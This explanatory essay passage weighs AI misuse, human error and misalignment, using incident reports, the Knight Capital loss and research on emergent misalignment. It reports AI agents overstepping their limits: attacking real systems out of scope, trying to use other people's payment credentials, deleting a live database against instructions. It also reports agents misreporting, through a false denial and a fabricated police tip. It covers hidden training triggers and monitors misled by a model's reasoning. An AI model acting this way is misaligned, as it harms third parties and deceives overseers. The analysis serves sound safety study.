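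### Which premises the cases weaken

UK AISI's replay should matter to anyone who, like the researcher Alex Turner, expects AI to do what people mean. It gives a small-scale example of a system crossing a limit it understands. Mythos 5 could say that an attack was out of scope and would hurt a real person, and it attacked anyway.

The cases also weaken the premise that developers will catch misalignment before release. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks did not detect misalignment this severe in Mythos 5. It had never tested models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real. It has since added such tests, and the next models did better on them. A defender of the premise could fairly cite this.

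The cases are no reason to fear dictators or terrorists with powerful AI any less, since an agent that will attack strangers to finish an exercise could be useful to them too.

### What the cases leave open about loss of control

None of these cases was a loss of control. The Claude runs ended when a session timed out, an allowance ran out, a target stopped responding or the model stopped by itself, and no model in those runs resisted a shutdown. In its four cases, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

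The research shows some of what a loss of control would require. While trying to register an account, Mythos 5 tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. Nobody had told it to get money, but money would have helped with the task. This is a small example of an instrumental incentive, though it is far from a system that accumulates resources to protect itself. The false denial in OpenAI's case is also relevant, because people can't correct behaviour they don't know about.

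How the incidents ended is only partly reassuring. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the last day of its incident. Anthropic didn't find the January Opus 4.6 break-in until August. The company found all four of its cases by searching old records, so nobody there stopped a run in progress. These cases therefore don't test whether people could have stopped an agent that was trying to continue.

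They also involve models with limited abilities. In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far but was also more capable of working around restrictions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's estimate that the risk of significant harm from that model's misaligned actions was "very low, but higher than for previous models". A model that misbehaves less often than its predecessor can still be more dangerous if the harm it can do when it misbehaves has grown faster than its reliability.

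## Work out how speed enlarges a human mistake

Human error contributed to most of the break-ins by AI agents. It can also do enormous damage through software that has no aims of its own, if the software works fast enough.

Someone makes an ordinary mistake, such as entering a wrong number in a rule. The AI system applies the mistake to one case after another, or builds further work on it, before anyone notices. By the time somebody stops the system, some of the results can't be undone, because money has left an account or a private file has reached a stranger.

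### A model with four factors

A simple formula gives the size of the damage:

harm = actions per hour × stopping time in hours × share of actions that do damage × damage per harmful action

Stopping time is the time between the first wrong action and when people halt the system. Suppose a shop manager makes a mistake in a refund rule, so one refund in ten is $100 too high. An employee who follows the rule by hand processes 60 refunds an hour, and an automated system processes 3,600.

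| Who follows the rule | Stopping time | Refunds sent | Wrong refunds (10%) | Loss at $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, 60 an hour | 30 minutes | 30 | 3 | $300 |
| Automated system, 3,600 an hour | 30 minutes | 1,800 | 180 | $18,000 |
| Automated system, 3,600 an hour | 35 seconds | 35 | 3.5 | $350 |

The manager made the same mistake in all three rows. A system that works 60 times faster does 60 times the damage unless people stop it 60 times sooner, which here means within 30 seconds. Sixty copies of a system that works at the employee's speed would have the same effect as one fast system.

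Automation can also lengthen the time it takes to stop a mistake. An employee who types in each refund might ask why a customer is getting $100 too much. If nobody handles the refunds one by one, the shop may not discover the error until it checks its accounts.

The last factor depends on whether people can reverse the action. No one can make people forget a leaked medical record they have read, but the shop can ask customers to return the extra money, so the lasting damage may be well below $100 a refund.

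### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The best-documented case predates AI agents. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after a technician forgot to update one computer. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which contains the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

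Knight used a program on eight servers to split up customers' orders and send them to stock exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the servers and missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on this feature, so when orders meant for the new code arrived on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old feature.

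The old feature had originally counted the shares traded for each order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't retest the feature. The server therefore kept sending orders to the exchanges after it had filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight lost an average of about $115 on each trade.

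Knight's staff had several chances to stop the faulty trading sooner. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the faulty feature. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw huge positions building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly trace them because the account held trades from several sources.

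Knight's technicians then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers began to run the old feature too. The formula assumes a constant number of actions per hour, but this attempt to stop the harm raised that number.

At the average rate, a halt after 35 seconds would have limited the damage to about 52,000 trades and $6 million. The damage might have been smaller still, because the early trades came before the failed repair and before Knight's own trading had moved prices so far. An automatic limit could have worked faster. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop trading. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, so at the average pace they would have passed $2 million in about a second.

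The SEC concluded that, without proper controls, the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether others could send wrong orders for a different reason. After the 2012 loss, it agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

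Knight is an imperfect guide to AI agents. Its program could only trade shares, while an agent with a browser and a company's passwords can spread a mistake across many kinds of work. But a capable agent might notice that 212 orders had turned into millions of trades and ask somebody about it, which Knight's program could not do.

### One command, one database

Sometimes a single action does all the damage. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses. Lemkin said publicly that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and that he had told the agent to make no further changes. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back.

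This was only partly human error, because the agent ignored an instruction. The human error was in the set-up, which let an experimental agent change the live database and relied on a written instruction to stop it from doing so. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate customers' test databases from their live ones.

The harm to Lemkin was complete after one command, so neither a slower agent nor a quick halt would have helped. Denying the agent access to the live data could have prevented it. The backup made the lasting damage much smaller than it first appeared. In the formula, restricting access and keeping backups both reduce the damage per harmful action.

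### Ten weeks and 35 seconds

Two reports from autumn 2026 suggest very different stopping times. One is about a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia, and the other is about a system that OpenAI built to halt its own models.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved killing and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched "the description", although the page contained no description of the killer.

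The instructions told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms. The person who wrote them probably didn't imagine a murder inquiry, an easy oversight when a system picks its pages at random. But Anthropic hadn't asked for an invented witness statement, so the model's behaviour was also at fault.

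Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Claude sent the tip on 18 July, and that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it until Anthropic found it in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September. The police said the tip went to spam and nobody passed it on to investigators, but they called the delay "unacceptable". Very little harm followed, because this was one action and nobody relied on it. The delay is more worrying than the tip, because a model sending one false statement an hour could have sent more than 1,700 in that time.

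OpenAI's figure looks much better, but it is narrower because it excludes the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do about it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt the output of models across the company's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also halt if the system itself breaks down.

In the refund example, suppose the shop takes 20 minutes to notice the wrong refunds, five minutes to decide what to do and five minutes to shut the system down. By then, the system has sent 1,800 refunds. Shutting it down in 35 seconds instead would reduce that to 1,535, a drop of only 15%. Halving the time it takes to notice would prevent 600. A fast halt is therefore most useful to a company that also has good monitoring. Control Room works with OpenAI's monitoring of its models, but it covers OpenAI's own research, not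 the agents that customers run.

A mistake that takes a long time to stop can do serious harm even if the system makes few decisions an hour. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care to give people with disabilities. Hoffmann reports that it miscalculated for more than 19% of the people in the programme because it mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. Many of them complained, but neither the state agency nor the supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

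### Hurried repairs in November 2026

AI can also make human mistakes more likely by giving people more to do in less time. AI tools now find security flaws quickly, and organisations have to repair these flaws before attackers can use them. Each repair changes a working system and may break it. More repairs increase the number of actions per hour in the formula, and less time to test each repair may increase the share of actions that do damage.

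This may have contributed to one of the outages of November 2026. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that a classified network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) went offline on 17 November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed repairs that he said had caused some systems to "not come back up". The repairs followed an October alert about PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI had helped to find the flaws behind that alert.

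The evidence is limited to one official's explanation in a television interview. The NSA said only that the outage happened during "scheduled routine maintenance". The two accounts may describe the same work, but nobody has published enough detail to show whether haste was the problem.

The other outages that month offer even less support. Microsoft said AI had not caused the failure of its email and office services on 11 November, which it blamed partly on a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delayed payments. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Somebody also broke into an unclassified system at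 the CIA, but that was a separate incident.

Organisations can't avoid the problem just by slowing down, because attackers can exploit a flaw until someone fixes it. An organisation that expects an attack within days may reasonably accept a higher risk of an outage.

### Why a human reviewer often misses the error

The usual safeguard is to have a person check what the system does, but people read slowly. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per refund can check 120 an hour, so the shop would need 30 reviewers to keep up with 3,600. If the system has to wait for a single reviewer's approval, it loses nearly all its speed, so the shop has a strong reason to let refunds through unchecked or rush the reviewer.

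Suppose instead that the reviewer checks a random one in 30 refunds and the rest go out without review. On average, the system sends about 30 wrong refunds before the reviewer sees one, whether wrong refunds are common or rare. Random checks may be acceptable when each mistake costs $100, but they are useless when one wrong action can delete a database.

Reviewers with enough time also miss errors. Hoffmann describes how the testing organisation ETS looked for cheating in an English test that immigrants to Britain had to take. Its software compared voices to find people who had sat the test for others. Over three years, it flagged 97% of the recordings, which should have made anyone doubt the software. Two employees had to agree before ETS invalidated a result, and they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government used the results to cancel thousands of visas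 and begin deportations.

Hoffmann thinks automation bias and anchoring probably influenced the reviewers. Automation bias is the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective and accurate than it is. Anchoring is the tendency to start from the machine's answer and stay close to it. Both are hard to detect in a single decision, because any one recording might really be suspicious. The problem becomes obvious only when somebody looks at the total. Similarly, comparing the orders entering Knight's program with those leaving it would have revealed the fault almost immediately.

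A second reviewer didn't prevent the ETS failure, but the SEC thought a simple double-check could have caught Knight's missed server. The difference may be that both ETS reviewers started from the software's result. A second technician at Knight could have checked all eight servers without relying on the first technician's work or the program's output.

Some reviewers notice a problem but are afraid to overrule the system, and better training wouldn't remove that fear. Many American states require doctors to consult a database before they prescribe certain drugs, and a tool called NarxCare uses it to score each patient's risk of misusing opioids. In some states, the police can see the data without a warrant. Hoffmann reports that doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the scores, and that some patients in pain struggle to get medicine they need.

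Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a military AI system creates a false sense of security and can sometimes make an accident more likely. For example, when an American F/A-18 fighter takes off from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps their hands off the control stick, because the computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections can cause a crash. The pilot should still watch closely. Kahn wants people to remain responsible, but thinks armed forces should design their systems, rules and training around the mistakes people are likely to make.

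The obvious remedies don't work reliably. According to Hoffmann, explaining how an AI system reached its answer sometimes makes people rely on it even more. People who know little about AI tend to follow its advice too readily, while those who know more may distrust it too much and so make less accurate decisions.

None of this shows how often human review fails. Hoffmann's cases come largely from press reports, and newspapers seldom report that a reviewer caught an error and nothing happened. Kahn argues about military systems and doesn't measure error rates. The evidence does show that a reviewer can fail in several predictable ways, so a company shouldn't rely on one as its only protection against a fast system.

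### A risk without a villain

Nobody at Knight intended to lose $460 million, and the program had no goal that conflicted with the company's. It ran the code that Knight had left on the eighth server. The result was something nobody wanted, but the loss is better described as human error than as a malfunction, because Knight could have prevented it on its own by checking its servers.

Even perfect protection against misuse wouldn't have helped, because no criminal was involved. Training a system to do what people intend would help only if the system could recognize a mistaken instruction. An AI agent may often be able to do this, but not when the mistake is in information it can't check. Knight needed a limit that stopped trading automatically. The shop needs a cap on total refunds per hour, and Lemkin needed his live data kept out of the agent's reach. These measures also limit the harm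 from a misaligned agent, which can make a human mistake worse.

Quinnipiac's question about humans and AI agents had no option for a loss like Knight's. Someone who expects a tired employee to misconfigure a fast system might answer "humans" because a person made the mistake, or "agents" because the system did the damage.

Counting people who mainly fear carelessness separately could change the result, since carelessness was also a common worry among the London researchers. If these people account for 20 of the 52 percentage points for "humans", giving them their own option would leave deliberate harm at 32% and autonomous agents at 33%. Nobody knows the real number, but a pollster could find out by adding a third answer, "people making mistakes with AI that nobody stops in time".

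## Check whether the risks add up, multiply or trade off

Even a poll with a third answer for human mistakes would make people choose one cause, but some harms have several. If a company accidentally leaves an agent connected to the internet and the agent attacks a stranger, the harm depends on both the mistake and the misalignment. Two causes interact when their joint harm differs from the sum of the harm each does alone. When they interact strongly, it may be impossible to say which is bigger.

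### A two-by-two example

Suppose a company has a 10% chance of making a serious error when it sets up an agent, and the agent has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned. Either problem alone costs $1 million. Both together cost $50 million, because the error gives the misaligned agent access to systems it should never have reached.

| | No error | Error |
|---|---|---|
| **No misalignment** | 81% chance, no harm | 9% chance, 1 unit |
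| **Misalignment** | 9% chance, 1 unit | 1% chance, 50 units |

Expected harm = (0.09 × 1) + (0.09 × 1) + (0.01 × 50) = 0.68

If the company eliminates errors, it still has a 10% chance of a misaligned agent that causes 1 unit of harm, so the expected harm falls by about 85%, to 0.10. Eliminating misalignment instead gives the same cut. The two cuts add up to about 171% because removing either cause also removes the 0.50 from the joint case. Someone can correctly say that 85% of this risk comes from human error, but can't conclude from this that only 15% comes from misalignment.

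The order of the repairs matters too. Eliminating misalignment is worth 0.58 units while the company still makes errors, but only 0.10 once it has stopped. A company that can make only one repair should therefore choose the cheaper or more reliable one, regardless of which risk it thinks is bigger.

All this depends on the joint cost of 50. The next table keeps the same probabilities and changes only that number.

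| How the harms combine | Cost of both together | Expected harm | Cut from removing one cause | Sum of the two cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They multiply | 50 | 0.68 | 85% | 171% |
| They add | 2 | 0.20 | 50% | 100% |
| They overlap | 1 | 0.19 | 47% | 95% |

When harms add up, each cause accounts for its own share, so people can rank the causes by how much harm each one does. Much everyday harm works this way. For example, a criminal who clones a voice in one city doesn't make a flattering chatbot in another city any more harmful. Harms overlap when one disaster leaves little for the other to destroy. If an engineered virus and a misaligned system could each kill everyone, both disasters together would be no worse than either one alone.

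### Routes from one risk to another

Nobody has measured the combined harm for AI in general, but one risk can make another worse in several ways. An error can give a misaligned system access, as in the example. Misalignment can also turn a small error into a large one. The partner that built Anthropic's hacking exercises made a small error when it gave a fictional company nearly the same name as a real one. A careful person would probably have stopped to ask, but Claude Opus 4.7 went through the records of 433 real users.

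A malicious user could delegate a crime to an agent that does more harm than the user intended. For example, a thief might tell an agent to rob one company, and the agent might publish malware that also infects a hospital. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who delegated most of the work to Claude, but nobody seems to have published a clear case of a criminal's agent exceeding its instructions. Misalignment can also reduce the harm from misuse, as it did when GPT-5.5 warned investors about a founder's deception in the simulation described earlier.

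Competition could make several risks worse at once. *Alignment is not all you need*, a LessWrong post, argues that a race may lead even safety-minded developers to release unsafe systems. If shorter testing doubled both probabilities in the example to 20%, expected harm would more than triple, from 0.68 to 2.32. If the harms simply added, it would double. The post argues from incentives and doesn't measure how much testing companies have skipped. Competitive pressure did remove a safeguard when the Uber engineers switched off their car's emergency brake, though that car used an older kind of AI.

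### Emergent misalignment

Training is another route. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't warn about it. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

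The same insecure code didn't produce similar misbehaviour when the users in the training examples asked for it, say for a security lesson. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that a model learns from the intent the examples imply as well as from their content.

Both human error and misuse can cause emergent misalignment, since a developer could fail to check training data and an attacker could plant bad examples in it. Checking the data may not prevent this. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on number sequences written by a misaligned model can cause misalignment, even after researchers remove numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

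Mixing good examples into the training data can hide misalignment from standard tests without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked what to do if bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation also passed the standard questions but misbehaved when the prompt resembled a coding task.

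The latest results suggest that susceptibility varies widely between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects the training didn't cover. They scored the change from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The two newest models changed least. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the effect.

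The results at both extremes need some caution. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. Qwen3.8 may have barely changed because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once.

They found that the usual eight-question test, which gives a single score, misses a lot. After training on insecure code, the models' average score on this test was zero, although their average discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Deception was already common before the fine-tuning and rose in every model, though barely in Qwen3.8.

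Researchers disagree about the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that bad examples strengthen a character that the model had already learned. Blocking the corresponding pattern of internal activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding the pattern to a model without this fine-tuning produced misaligned answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a model misbehaves more on questions that it represents internally as close to the training examples, and they reject the idea of a switch to an evil character. The correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Reformatting the examples without changing their content roughly halved the effect.

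The blocking experiment is better evidence of a cause, because researchers changed the model and observed the result. But Li and colleagues found that the internal pattern for one dataset can be almost unrelated to the pattern for another, so blocking one may not protect against the others. If they are right about distance, developers could predict before training where a model is most likely to go wrong.

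Emergent misalignment shows that a small human act can have broad effects, but not that those effects are catastrophic. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. A model that recommends violence to a bored user endangers that user, but it falls short of being an agent that carries out a long plan.

### The misconfigured tests, cause by cause

The break-ins during Anthropic's hacking exercises are a good case for asking what would have happened without each cause.

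| Cause removed | What would probably have happened |
|---|---|
| The open internet connection | No break-ins |
| The lack of a rule about which systems were off limits | Fewer attacks, and none by Opus 4.7 in replays where the operator forbade access |
| The decision to run without misuse safeguards | The filters on a public Claude model would have blocked the three main incidents |
| The models' misalignment | Fewer attacks, but probably still some |

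The last row is the hardest to test, because nobody has a perfectly aligned model to substitute. Anthropic instead let other models take over at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back on the next step in about 23% of replays, while Claude Opus 5 always did. But when Opus 5 took over from the internal research model at a similar point, it almost never held back. Each replay covered only one step, so Opus 5 might still have attacked later in the replays where it held back.

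Either removing the connection or keeping the safeguards on would have prevented nearly all the harm in the three main incidents, and a better model would have prevented much of it. The shares of harm that each change would have prevented add up to far more than 100%, as in the two-by-two example. This helps explain how Anthropic could call the events closer to an operational failure in July and emphasise misalignment in September. It had changed its mind about the models, but the open connection played the same part in both accounts.

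Misalignment also weakened a safeguard meant to detect it. Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. A company that relied on such a monitor would have taken longer to stop the misaligned model.

Human error played a similar role in the UK AI Security Institute's incident. Its testers set unsolvable tasks and, according to Cyber Daily, hadn't realised that models with alignment training still needed to be told not to trick people. The missing instruction would have done no harm if the model had respected outsiders without being told to.

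### Should the distinction go?

If misuse and misalignment are so entangled, perhaps people should stop separating them, as Ngo (2024) proposes in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI. Ngo argues that once AI systems are agents, misusing one means telling it to go off and do something by itself. After that first step, what follows looks much the same as when a misaligned agent starts without being told to.

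Ngo argues that the technical work also overlaps. Developers need to monitor users for misuse and AI systems for misalignment, and they can use much of the same equipment for both. A system that secretly waits for a chance to change its behaviour resembles one in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger. Secret messages between AI systems resemble jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) because both are inputs that lead a system to do something bad.

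For governments, Ngo thinks it matters more who is involved. Someone who fears that terrorists will make biological weapons may want to keep powerful models closed, but someone who fears that states will make them may want the models open, because states will have the technology anyway and everyone else needs a defence. Likewise, a misaligned system on one remote server is a very different problem from one that runs throughout a major army.

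Ngo therefore suggests talking about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try "to grab power in illegitimate ways". They range from terrorist groups to large organisations. Either the humans or the AI systems may be in charge, and it's possible that nobody knows which. Ngo says the defenders usually don't need to know who is in charge.

The research on emergent misalignment supports part of this. A model that misbehaves only when a question mentions fishing poses much the same detection problem whether an attacker planted the trigger or a developer created it by accident. But the research also gives a reason to keep the distinction, because a test for one problem could miss the other. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code models with models they had trained to comply with harmful requests. The compliant models helped with harmful requests but didn't become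 broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models usually refused such requests but gave harmful answers to innocent questions.

The new category also leaves out a lot. Anthropic's models were trying to finish an exercise, not to grab power, and Knight Capital's loss didn't involve an attempt to grab power either. Ngo's proposal is about the most dangerous groups, so it would be a poor replacement for a general classification of harm.

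It can also matter whether a person ordered the attack. The police can arrest a person who gives an agent criminal orders, and that may end the attack. If the agent attacked without being told to, arresting its owner won't correct it, and other copies may do the same. Defenders may not need to know in the first hour whether a person gave the order, but they will need to know before they can prevent a repeat.

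*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) distinguishes three interacting sources of misalignment: the system's objectives, the information people have about it, and its principals, meaning the people it is supposed to serve. On this view, people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve that. A system that perfectly serves a dictator has the right objectives from the dictator's point of view, but it is badly aligned for everyone else. Ngo's category would cover this system too, but it wouldn't show which of the three sources needs fixing.

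### Can alignment make misuse worse?

Merging the two risks would also hide a possible conflict between them. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AGI "tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is". If the operators want to dominate everyone else, an aligned AGI would help them do it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who quote this argument, think it is hasty, because a system could instead be aligned with the interests of everyone who matters morally. There would then be no one outside that group for it to harm.

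Alignment also comes in degrees. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish a system whose goals match its owner's today from one whose goals keep matching as the owner's wishes change. A system that updates its goals is more useful for a long plot, while one with fixed goals is harder to misuse but may become misaligned when its owner changes course. So there may be ways to make an AI takeover less likely without helping dictators, but whether real techniques do this is an empirical question.

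They conclude that several current techniques probably don't. Training on human ratings makes a model more helpful and honest, which also makes it a better source of dangerous information. The same training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, and a little fine-tuning can remove the refusals. A dictator who controls a developer, or a thief who steals a model, can use the same techniques to give the model new goals.

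Steering is a flexible tool that changes a model's internal activity while it works. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used it on a model that had become misaligned after training on risky financial advice. Steering the model towards honesty cut its rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that developers can also use similar techniques to make a model less honest.

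Alignment can increase the risk of misuse and still be worth having, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a misaligned AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself and is too hard to control for anyone to misuse. An aligned AGI has no chance of causing one by itself, but there is a 10% chance that somebody will use it to cause an equally bad catastrophe. Alignment then raises the risk of misuse from 0% to 10% but cuts the total risk from 30% to 10%. It would increase the total risk only if the chance of misuse were higher than 30%.

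The example may also overstate how much alignment research contributes to misuse. Customers pay for systems that do as they are told, so companies would work on obedience even if they didn't care about safety. Stopping safety research might therefore prevent little misuse. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) suggests that governments and other public-interest bodies focus their support on alignment work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. That is a sensible response to the conflict, because companies already have a reason to fund the profitable part of alignment work.

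### Sort the safeguards

A safeguard may help with both risks, help mainly with one, or reduce one by increasing the other.

| Safeguard | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Keep agents away from systems they don't need | Helps | Helps |
| Block attacks with automatic filters | Helps | Helps |
| Slow a race between developers | Helps | Helps |
| Require outside risk assessments before release | Helps | Helps |
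| Check customers' identities | Helps | Little effect |
| Remove dangerous biology from training data | Helps | Little effect |
| Remove training tasks that reward cheating | Little effect | Helps |
| Train a system to follow any instruction from its operator | Makes worse | Helps |
| Make a system resist changes to its goals | Helps | Makes worse if the goals are wrong |
| Test hacking skills with open internet access and filters off | Helps | Makes worse during the test |

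The filters are in the top group because they can block an attack whether a person or a model chose it. Access limits also protect against human error, so they are useful to people who disagree about the ranking. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect social measures, such as slowing AI races, to produce fewer conflicts than technical ones.

A safeguard can be useful even if it doesn't last. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of openly available protein models was effective, but that later fine-tuning might undo its effect.

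The last row describes the UK AISI tests, which were meant to reduce misuse but gave a misaligned model the chance to attack real people. Testers can reduce this trade-off by using a sealed copy of the internet, though that may make the results less realistic.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run and modify it, belongs in more than one row. It lets independent researchers look for misalignment, but it also lets criminals remove the model's refusals. It may also stop a few companies or governments from controlling the technology, which would make one of the worst kinds of misuse less likely. So whether publication increases or reduces misuse overall depends partly on whether criminals or governments are the greater threat.

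## Update the ranking in numbers

Some safeguards reduce one risk but increase the other, so anyone choosing safeguards needs a rough estimate of how likely and how bad each risk is. New evidence should change that estimate, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the numbers takes judgement.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Someone who gives a claim a 20% chance gives an 80% chance to its being false, so the odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. As in the example about films, the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update, multiply the two:

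new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a person starts with a 20% belief that misalignment will cause serious harm within ten years. An AI agent then breaks into a stranger's computer during routine work. The person thinks such an incident had a 40% chance of happening this year if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false, so the ratio is 4. The odds go from 1 to 4 to 4 to 4, which is a belief of 50%. (All these numbers are invented.)

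Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 possible futures, the claim is true in 200 and false in 800. The incident happens in 80 of the 200 (40%) and in 80 of the 800 (10%). So the claim is true in half of the 160 futures where the incident happens.

The same count shows that a year without an incident should lower the belief from 20% to about 14%, because 120 futures remain in which the claim is true and 720 in which it is false. Anyone who would become more worried after an incident has to become at least slightly less worried when none happens.

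People who agree on the ratio can still reach very different probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the sceptics ended at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20%. An observation with a ratio of 4 would take the sceptics to about 0.5% and the concerned group to 50%. The sceptics would need five independent observations of that strength to pass 50%.

### Two reports of one incident

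Suppose two newspapers report the break-in, and the person multiplies the odds by 4 for each report, reaching 4 to 1, or a belief of 80%. If the second newspaper only repeats the first, its report is equally likely whether or not the claim is true. Its ratio is then 1, and the belief should stay at 50%.

This mistake is common even when people know exactly where their information comes from. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid participants to guess a number from four computers' independent estimates. In one task the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw the first computer's 12 and its average with each of the other estimates (10.5, 11 and 6). Participants could work backwards to the original estimates, but many just averaged the numbers they saw, which gives 9.88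 and counts the 12 several times.

Most participants either corrected fully for the overlap or hardly at all. The error nearly disappeared when they had only two pieces of information to combine. Most people also got the answer right after seeing both versions of the problem, so they could do the arithmetic but had initially missed the overlap.

The Hugging Face break-in counts as one incident, even though Hugging Face, OpenAI and the research organisation METR all published accounts of it. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of 18 incidents, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Those agents exchanged messages on a shared board, so their choices weren't 700 independent observations. Some other agents refused to join because they considered it unethical.

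Anthropic's four incidents involved different models but the same partner's misconfigured exercises, so they count as more than one observation but less than four.

### From belief to ranking

Ranking misalignment against misuse requires estimates of how likely each is and how much damage it would do. Suppose misuse has a 60% chance of causing serious harm, and that harm would amount to 1 unit of damage. The expected harm from misuse is then 0.60. The table shows the expected harm from misalignment at each probability in the example.

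| Damage if misalignment causes serious harm | At 20% | At 50% | At the mistaken 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1 unit | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 units | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 5 units | 1.00 | 2.50 | 4.00 |

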